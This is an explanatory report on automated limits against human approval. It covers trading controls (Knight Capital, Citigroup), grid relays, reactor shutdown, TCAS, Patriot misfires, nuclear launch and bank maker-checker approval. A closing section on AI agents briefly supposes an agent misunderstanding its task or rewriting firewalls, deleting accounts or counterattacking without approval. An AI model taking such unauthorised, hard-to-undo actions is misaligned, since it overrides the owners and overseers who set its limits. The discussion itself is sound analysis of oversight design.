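In the United States, brokers that can send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers, must use pre-set limits. People choose these limits and machines enforce them, so orders within them don't need individual approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted this requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule.

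The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out two kinds of financial check. A broker must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to be duplicates.

Suppose a broker lets a hedge fund buy up to $50 million of shares a day, with no order above $1 million and no price more than 5% from the last trade. (These numbers are invented.) The fund's program might send 2,000 orders in a morning without anyone at the broker reviewing them. If a bug adds three zeros to an order, the size check rejects it. If a bug repeatedly sends the same reasonable-looking order, the check for duplicates should catch it, and if it doesn't, the $50 million limit stops the buying.

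Under this rule, people still choose the limits, review the controls at least once a year, and receive reports of trades as soon as they happen. The chief executive must certify the controls annually. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the dollar amounts of the limits are a matter of business judgement, but the broker should be able to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully limit its exposure.

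The same SEC staff guidance lets a broker rely on manual checks only when the order is manual from start to finish, for example when a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades in person. If carrying out the trade involves any electronic system, the checks must be automated. So a broker can't satisfy the rule by having a person approve each electronic order, even if the broker accepts the delay.

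Automated checks also add very little delay. *Market Access Rule a Byproduct of High Speed Trading*, an article in the trade publication Markets Media, reports that specialised chips can carry them out in nanoseconds (thousandths of a microsecond). That sounds a bit like the chip sellers' own claim, but even a check that took a microsecond would add little next to a typical margin of 46 microseconds.

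Before the rule, a firm could gain time by skipping the checks. Some brokers gave customers "naked" access, in which orders went to the exchange under the broker's identity without passing through its controls. FINRA's *Market Access*, a page by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, notes that the rule effectively prohibits this. Because the rule binds every broker with market access, none of them should lose customers to a rival that offers unchecked orders. A law can therefore require a safeguard and also reduce the competitive pressure to drop it, at least if regulators enforce the law.

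### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure came a year after brokers had to start complying. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written code to let its customers take part. The code went into a router, a program that splits each incoming order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers also reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

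Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold, and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server on the morning of 1 August, it sent small orders for each of them without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of sales it hadn't meant to make, and it lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

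Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

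Several automatic limits were missing:

- Knight had no capital limit for the whole firm that would block further orders.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.
- The main risk monitor worked only after trades had happened. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

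If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. No supervisor could have reacted that quickly, but a program could have. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight's failure is poor evidence that competition forces firms to give up human review. Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising, arguing that no high-frequency firm could keep many humans in its loops and stay profitable, so people struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. People do struggle with that, but Knight seems mostly to have neglected human checks that would not have slowed its trading. A second technician could have checked the servers days before the market opened, and somebody could have read the emails. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" by a second technician could have averted the disaster.

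Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was small next to the August 2012 trading loss, and the risk of such a loss should have been reason enough for any firm to install the limits.

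### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup did have a person confirm the order that went wrong in May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the two UK regulators that fined the bank's London arm about £62 million between them, describe it almost minute by minute. (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England.)

On the morning of 2 May, a UK public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction covering many stocks. The order screen had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

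The trader did check the size, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed that was down. The software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked about right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which nobody on the trading desk could override. The others were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once, and did. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

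| Stage | What happened | Stopped | Still live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Trader overrode the soft blocks; hard blocks cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader clicked OK | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Entry to the execution system | Software refused seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Trading | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
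| After 14 minutes | Trader noticed and cancelled | The rest, apart from $1.4 billion already sold | Nothing |

Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the selling.

Human approval stopped nothing at the two points where the trader could have cancelled everything. This resembles the testers' approval of dangerous commands, except that here the request was also badly designed. One soft block should have shown the value of the whole basket, but without the data feed it displayed only that the value "cannot be found", and it was at the bottom of the list.

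Other people didn't catch the mistake in time either. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and its stand-ins didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team, whose software filtered out nearly all the suspension alerts, emailed the stand-ins 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a risk screen for another reason, and needed three more minutes to cancel.

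The trader had time to find the error only because the software was spreading the sales over the day. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. An order this slow could also have waited a minute for a second person's approval, as large payments often do, with almost no effect on the trade, so the need for speed can't explain why no second person checked it.

The FCA and the PRA both put more weight on a missing hard block. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by the time of the incident it was $4 billion. That limit would have cancelled the whole order, but the bank had not extended it to the London desk. Citigroup added it there eleven days after the incident and cut the limit on each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million.

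Even so, $4 billion is almost seventy times what the trader meant to sell. A basket limit has to leave room for the largest genuine trade, so a mistake ten times too large could still get through. Staff also have to maintain the limits. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, they raised the price move needed to suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the setting again until after the incident. The PRA also found that derivatives traders had made 985 changes to another maximum-value control in about a year without the approval that bank policy required. If people can change limits as easily as they can click through a warning, the pressure to remove approval may become pressure to loosen the limits.

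Automatic limits can cause losses too. In 2018 a Citigroup client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that handled rejections split up the purchase and entered part of it before the close, but didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The desk's screen listed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency. So a trading firm with good limits still needs people to handle the orders the limits stop, and those people can have a queue and a deadline like any other reviewer.

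### Making microseconds worthless

Budish and colleagues argue that the market's speed comes from how exchanges handle orders, and that exchanges could change it.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trader has offered shares at £10, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.05. The trader tries to cancel the offer while several others try to buy at the old price. The exchange has to process one message first, even if everyone sees the news at the same time and has identical equipment. Traders who post offers know that they'll sometimes sell at the old price, so they charge other investors slightly more to cover the loss. A trader also profits from being a microsecond faster than everyone else, however fast everyone already is.

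In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and processes them together at one price. The New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, suggests intervals of 100 or 10 milliseconds. If one firm is 50 microseconds faster than another and news arrives at a random moment, the faster firm gets into an earlier 100-millisecond auction only about one time in 2,000. Otherwise both firms are in the same auction and have to outbid each other for shares still offered at the old price. The trader offering those shares also nearly always has time to cancel.

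At these intervals a person still can't approve each order, but a firm that loses nothing by taking another millisecond can run slower, more thorough machine checks. Budish and colleagues told the US futures regulator, the CFTC, that batching would remove the incentive to give up reliable code for speed. They also expected fewer sudden market crashes, because more shares would be on offer at any moment. These predictions come from theory, but they are plausible. Human approval would require intervals of many seconds or minutes, which would be a problem for investors who need to trade while prices are moving.

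A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange deliberately delays orders. The best-known example is IEX, a US exchange that the SEC approved in 2016, which holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. The delay gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders that follow the wider market before a faster trader can take them at the old price. Traders still race each other, because an equal delay for everyone doesn't change who arrives first.

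Other exchanges have proposed delaying only traders who want to accept an existing offer, so that whoever posted it has time to cancel. This does more to stop races, but investors can see an offer, try to accept it, and find that it has gone. The SEC rejected such a plan from Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020 because the exchange hadn't shown that the unequal treatment was fair.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and that ending them would cut the market's cost of trading by 17%, which matters to large investors. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks in London, and their own range runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Some critics doubt that the races are much of a problem, and a high-frequency trading lobbyist called widespread profits from them "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary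 savers needn't worry, since they put the cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade.

Switching to auctions is also hard in practice because US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, by the same paper's count. If only one exchange switched, its prices would be slightly out of date between auctions, and traders who wanted certainty at once could trade elsewhere. Switching would be easier if all the exchanges did it together, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what, if anything, to require.

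Exchanges already use batch auctions where speed matters less. Many open and close the trading day with one, and some European venues run short auctions during the day. But Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Exchanges may also want the races to continue. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which introduces a talk by Budish, notes that modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than from trading fees. Traders pay for the fastest data and for space near the exchange's computers, and they would pay much less if a few microseconds no longer decided who got the trade.

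## Missile defence, reactors and aircraft: deadlines shorter than human reaction

In trading, the deadline comes from rivals and exchanges could relax it by changing their rules, but nobody can relax the deadline for responding to a short circuit or an incoming missile. Whether a person can approve the protective action in time then depends mostly on how much time is available and how much the person needs.

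The time available for human approval is the time between the first sign of danger and the damage, minus the time the protective action needs to work. In that time, a person must notice the warning, understand it and act. If there is too little time for all three, an approval gate makes the protection useless. A person can react to a light in 200 milliseconds, but that includes almost no understanding. Designers of collision-avoidance equipment for airliners allow a trained pilot five seconds just to start obeying a spoken command. Working out an unfamiliar fault can take many minutes, and the designer has to plan for a slow operator in bad conditions.

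| Danger | Time available | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | A few tenths of a second | A relay disconnects the line |
| Fighter jet diving at the ground | Often a few seconds | The autopilot pulls up unless the pilot overrides it |
| Supersonic missile skimming the sea | About 30 seconds | The crew approves each shot, or lets the system fire |
| Airliners on a collision course | 15 to 35 seconds after the command | Equipment on board gives the command and the pilots fly it |
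| Reactor fault | Seconds for shutdown, longer for cooling | Automatic systems first, operators later |
| Nuclear missile attack | Roughly 10 to 30 minutes | A national leader decides |

This test shows only whether approval is possible, not whether an automatic action would be right or a person with plenty of time would decide well.

### Relays and reactors

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings suggest a short circuit. A fast relay recognises the fault in about one cycle of the alternating current, or 17 milliseconds on the American grid. The breaker takes another two or three cycles, so the line is off in less than a tenth of a second. If the fault lasts a few tenths of a second, nearby generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid, and a person would need most of that time just to react.

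Relays can also respond wrongly to a situation that people had time to deal with. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed soon after 2 p.m., and the company's operators didn't realise that they were losing lines from 3:05 onwards. The joint US-Canadian task force on the blackout found that the operators might still have prevented it as late as 3:46 by cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but they didn't. Just before 4:06 a relay on an important line responded to heavy load and low voltage as if they were a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line. Other relays tripped within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

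The North American body that sets grid standards later addressed this in a rule on relay settings. Relays must detect every fault without interfering with the operators' ability to take remedial action. Relays therefore handle short circuits and leave overloads, which usually take minutes to do damage, to the operators as far as possible.

Reactor designers make a similar division. US federal design criteria require a system that shuts the reactor down automatically before it exceeds its safety limits. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the control rods drop into the core in about three seconds. But the fuel still gives off around 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown, so it still needs cooling.

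For this longer job, several countries don't let the safety analysis count on anything operators do in the first 30 minutes. European utilities' shared requirements for new plants set this period at 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. If a broken pipe would expose the fuel after 20 minutes unless someone opened a valve, the designer would have to make the valve open by itself or give the plant enough water to last longer. Training operators to open it in five minutes wouldn't satisfy the rule. The US regulator will consider crediting earlier actions if the plant's owner can show that operators have time for them. The AP1000, a reactor that cools itself by gravity and natural circulation, needs no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents it is designed to handle.

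Giving operators half an hour is partly a way to let them understand the fault before anyone depends on them. But the rule only governs what a safety analysis can take credit for, so operators can still act early and do harm. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and the emergency pumps came on by themselves about two minutes later. Operators misread their instruments as showing too much water and cut the flow less than three minutes after that, and part of the core melted.

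### Who commands the pilot

Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. It usually warns the crew 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds ahead, which commands the crew to climb or descend without waiting for a controller's approval. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

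On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was alone, covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system. The German accident investigators set out the last minute in detail:

- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend.
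- 36 seconds before it, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.
- The cargo crew obeyed TCAS. The Russian co-pilot pointed out that the equipment said to climb, but the crew kept descending.
- 29 seconds before the collision, the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction.

The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had manoeuvred contrary to the TCAS command. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction should take precedence. A very similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001.

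Since November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, has required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

The reason for this rule is that TCAS works from fresher measurements than a controller does, and its commands to the two aircraft are safe only as a pair. The rule doesn't require TCAS to have better judgement in general, since a controller knows about weather, traffic and intentions that TCAS ignores. When one crew follows TCAS and the other follows a controller, both may descend. Giving a human authority over one half of a coordinated action was worse here than either having the controller act earlier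 or having both crews follow TCAS.

Some military aircraft also fly themselves briefly in an emergency. The US Air Force began putting automatic ground-collision avoidance into its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then hands control back. It acts later than an alert pilot normally would, so that it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his jet out of the resulting dive while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. The system has saved at least ten pilots.

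Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a designer overestimates how quickly people can intervene. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The time-available test therefore applies to supervision too, since the power to interrupt a system is of little use if the supervisor can't act before the damage is done.

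### From approving each shot to stopping the system

The same arithmetic applies to missile defence, where the attacker is trying to shorten the time the defender has to respond. If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile flies at 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then reaches the ship in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 33 seconds at 850 metres per second. The ship's last defence is often a rapid-firing gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx, and the faster missile covers the last two kilometres to the ship in less than three seconds.

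Ship and ground systems therefore have several modes. In the semi-automatic mode of Patriot, an American ground-based system, the computer tracks and classifies an object and recommends an engagement, but an operator has to approve the shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at whatever meets the criteria unless an operator stops it. The Navy's Aegis system works similarly, using rules the crew enters in advance about a threat's speed, height, direction and other features. Switching to automatic mode replaces the operator's approval of each shot with a power to veto it. The crew still decides what to fire at, but earlier and for a whole class of targets.

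US policy on these weapons names both reasons for giving up approval of each shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that target objects rather than people and protect installations with personnel or platforms with people on board, when used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". These exempt weapons must still go through testing and the usual approvals for new weapons.

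Human approval takes too long in a time-critical attack. In a saturation attack, approvals queue because too many missiles arrive at once. If 20 missiles will hit within 90 seconds and each approval takes 10 seconds, one operator can approve only nine shots, even if the first approval comes well in time.

The exemption has grown since 2012, when the directive's first version covered only the defence of crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 text adds networked defence, so the weapon can be some distance from the installation it protects. It also adds a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This one isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, and no lives on board depend on it, though there may still be good reasons to protect an expensive drone automatically.

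The directive doesn't require a human to approve each shot for any other autonomous weapon either. War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon completes its engagement within the intended time and area. If the weapon can't do that, it must stop or get further input from an operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the appropriate level of judgement depends on factors including the time available to engage, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

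### Three deaths in 2003

Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, and supervision failed differently in the two cases.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The aircraft's identification signal wasn't working. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men on the aircraft. The British Board of Inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the classification criteria were too broad, since they covered missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had covered little about false alarms.

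The board also thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so some approval latency would have been useful in itself here. A minute was enough time to press the button and possibly to notice that something was odd, but the crew had no independent picture of the sky to check the screen against.

On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic-missile track had appeared, and a commander told the battery to bring its launchers to readiness. Nobody meant this as an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge could still intervene, but they did not clearly know what the system would do next.

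In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. Even a system that mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The task force concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and that crews needed more involvement and control in conditions like those of 2003, when each missile was urgent but there was no saturation attack.

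More human involvement wouldn't be enough by itself, because people who expect an attack can misjudge what their instruments record correctly, even with minutes to decide. In July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes approved the missiles that shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew was also fighting small boats at the time. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

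### The pressure to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and annual reviews afterwards. The 2023 wording may therefore be replaced soon, if it hasn't been already. The memorandum calls both for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it doesn't specify what should happen to the exemption for time-critical attacks.

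A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that an update that significantly weakened safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The Patriot cases support his worry about testing more than they support a general demand for human approval. Better criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado without slowing the crew's decision.

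Congress has also drafted rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft is more specific than the House's, which defers more to the Pentagon, and that it was uncertain whether the rules would pass.

Some of the delays the Pentagon wants to remove happen long before anyone fires. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told officials in November to record any delay or denial of their requests to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". This is reasonable, since a base that waits months for permission to defend itself may be unprotected when a drone arrives. But approving a weapon for a base, unlike approving a shot, can take days without missing any physical deadline. If officials log the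 harm from every delay but not the bad requests that slow approval stopped, the records will always make faster approval look better.

The case for automatic firing is also weaker when software chooses targets for an attack, because an attacking force, unlike a ship facing an incoming missile, can often wait for someone to check a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Some targets do impose a short deadline, such as a mobile launcher that will soon drive away. In other cases the deadline comes from the commander's wish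 to strike more targets per day, which is more like a software firm's backlog than an incoming missile.

Militaries can also require human approval for a weapon that doesn't technically need it. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to find and track targets on their own. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage.

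### Nuclear launch

Nuclear retaliation would be a strong candidate for automation if short deadlines were the only consideration. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15. Detecting the launch, assessing it, briefing the president and transmitting an order use up much of that time. The president might have less than ten minutes to decide, which is too little time to investigate.

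States have nevertheless insisted on a human decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

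The Soviet Union came closest to removing human approval from a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation after a strike had killed the leadership. According to the historian David Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but built one that left the last step to officers in a protected bunker. That step came only after someone had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the leadership had failed.

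The main reason to accept the delay is the harm a false alarm could do. An airliner that responds to a false alarm loses a few hundred feet of altitude, while a false missile warning could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to use only five missiles, and that he distrusted a new system which the ground radars hadn't confirmed, both reasons from outside the program's own data. One officer's good judgement is little evidence of how often others would do as well, but no state can run an experiment to find out.

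A country can also lengthen the deadline. Missiles on hidden submarines can survive a first strike, so a country that has them can retaliate without having to launch on warning. Nuclear states have spent enormous sums on such forces, partly to give their leaders more time. In other systems too, it is often possible to reduce the harm a delay does instead of removing the person who causes it.

### How far AI agents resemble these cases

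The successful automatic systems have narrow jobs. A relay opens a breaker, a shutdown system inserts rods, and TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend. Engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate what will happen, and they can set the limits and test them before the system acts alone. A shutdown also usually leaves the reactor safer, so a false alarm is more likely to cost money than to kill anyone.

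Missile defence fits this description least well, and that mismatch caused some of the worst damage its automation has done. Ballistics can predict where an object is going but not whether it carries a friendly pilot, and an enemy will try to cause sensor errors. Even on the power grid, the relay in 2003 measured the current and voltage correctly but misclassified an overload as a fault.

A general-purpose AI agent shares few of these features. A coding agent with access to a shell can delete a file, publish a password or change a database, and the same command can be right in one project and disastrous in another. Whether it is right depends on what somebody wanted, which can't be worked out from physics. Unlike a relay, an agent can also misunderstand its task, which was the main reason developers gave Wu and colleagues for stepping in. Developers can test agents extensively, but only on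 a sample of jobs, and the next user may ask for something unlike any of them.

Most agents don't face this kind of deadline either. If a bug fix waits for approval until after lunch, the owner loses time and perhaps a customer, but the approval still comes in time for the fix to work. The owner may find the delay unacceptable, but can't argue that asking a human is impossible.

Some of an agent's jobs have deadlines of seconds. When an intruder is copying files from a company's network, disconnecting the affected computer can't wait for an administrator to wake up. The company can define that action narrowly, test the trigger on past incidents and let staff reconnect the machine in the morning. An ordinary program without AI may be able to do this. Urgency doesn't justify letting the agent rewrite the company's firewall, delete accounts or counterattack on its own, because those actions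 are harder to limit in advance and may be harder to undo. Such limits can cover more of an agent's work than disconnecting a computer, but somebody has to translate what the owner wants into limits that a machine can check.

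## Two-person approval of payments

Few payments have to leave a bank within seconds, so banks can keep an approval step that high-speed traders can't use. Under this control, which banks call maker-checker or four-eyes, one person enters a transaction and a different person must release it. US supervisors have expected it for at least two decades, and two failures at Citigroup show what the second person, and even a third, can miss.

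### From entry to release

Suppose a company asks its bank to wire $2 million to a supplier. The FFIEC's *Wholesale Payment Systems Booklet* (2004), a manual from the joint council of US bank supervisors, describes the steps. A clerk in the wire room keys in the payment. It then goes to a second terminal, where another employee verifies that the details are accurate and that someone with the authority to order the payment did so. The bank waits for this check before sending the payment to the Federal Reserve, whose Fedwire system moves the money. The bank may also telephone the company to confirm the order.

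The bank creates an audit trail as it processes payments. It records telephone orders and keeps the tapes for at least 30 days, and each Fedwire message has a sequence number, so a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing. The equipment described in the booklet is long out of date, but newer manuals call for the same separation of duties.

Banks and their customers also vary the number and rank of approvers with the amount. Citibank's *Manual and Electronic Payment Security Best Practices* advises clients to have at least two people approve every transaction, with clear approval limits and an authority matrix (a table of who may approve what). In a hypothetical matrix, two clerks can release up to $100,000, payments up to $1 million need a supervisor as the checker, and larger payments need a senior manager as well. RBS, a British bank, lets business customers choose the amount at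 which a second person has to review a payment, so a small firm's bookkeeper might pay a $300 bill alone but need the owner's approval for $30,000.

The rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal. An employee who can both enter and release payments can pay himself, but under maker-checker he needs an accomplice or a colleague's password. Examiners who follow *Wire Transfers* (2024), from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, therefore verify that nobody who can send wires has more than one set of credentials. They also check that the people who grant access to the system are separate from those who enter or approve payments. The NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, for credit unions, adds a third role, the reconciler, who compares the records afterwards and neither sends nor receives wires. *Payment Systems* (2021), from the OCC, which supervises national banks, tells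 examiners to check whether staff have to take two weeks off, presumably because a fraud that needs daily concealment tends to surface while the person hiding it is away.

These manuals guide examiners and don't require every bank to follow the same procedure. For a small bank with only a few people to send wires, the 2004 booklet accepted rotation of duties and internal reviews instead of complete separation of duties.

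Maker-checker also catches accidental errors. If clerks mistype one payment in 1,000 and the checker catches nine in ten of these errors, one payment in 10,000 goes out wrong. A second checker who also caught nine in ten would cut that to one in 100,000. But these figures hold only if the checkers' mistakes are independent of one another.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it Citibank's own money, as if Revlon had paid off the loan three years early.

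Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan explained in a February 2021 ruling how this happened. Some of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Revlon was paying the interest due up to that day. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no easy way to do this while leaving the rest of the loan in place. The workaround was to record the whole loan as repaid, which released the interest, and to divert the principal to a "wash account", which keeps money inside the bank. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled principal, front and fund.

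Three people had to approve the payment, which Citibank called six-eye review:

- The maker, who worked in India for the contractor Wipro, entered the wash account in the principal field only. He believed that this was enough to keep the principal in the bank.
- The checker, also at Wipro in India, reviewed the entry and believed the same thing.
- The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, received an email stating that the principal was set to go to the wash account. He shared the belief too, and replied that it looked good.

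Flexcube then displayed one more warning, that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning didn't show the amount. Some interest was supposed to go out, so the warning looked normal, and the employee who saw it clicked yes.

The entry matched the plan, as each reviewer could confirm, but the plan was wrong. All three misunderstood the software in the same way, so three approvals gave hardly more protection against this error than one. A reviewer who had opened the manual might have caught it. Any of them might also have caught it if the last warning had shown that roughly $900 million was about to be paid out.

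Staff noticed the error while reviewing the transactions the next day, and at first blamed the software. Citibank asked for the money back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of fund managers who had received more than $500 million refused.

The managers relied on a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed if it had no notice that the payment was a mistake. Furman ruled for them, and Citibank's reputation for careful controls helped their case. The payments matched what Revlon owed to the penny, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suppose that a bank like Citibank had made a mistake of this size.

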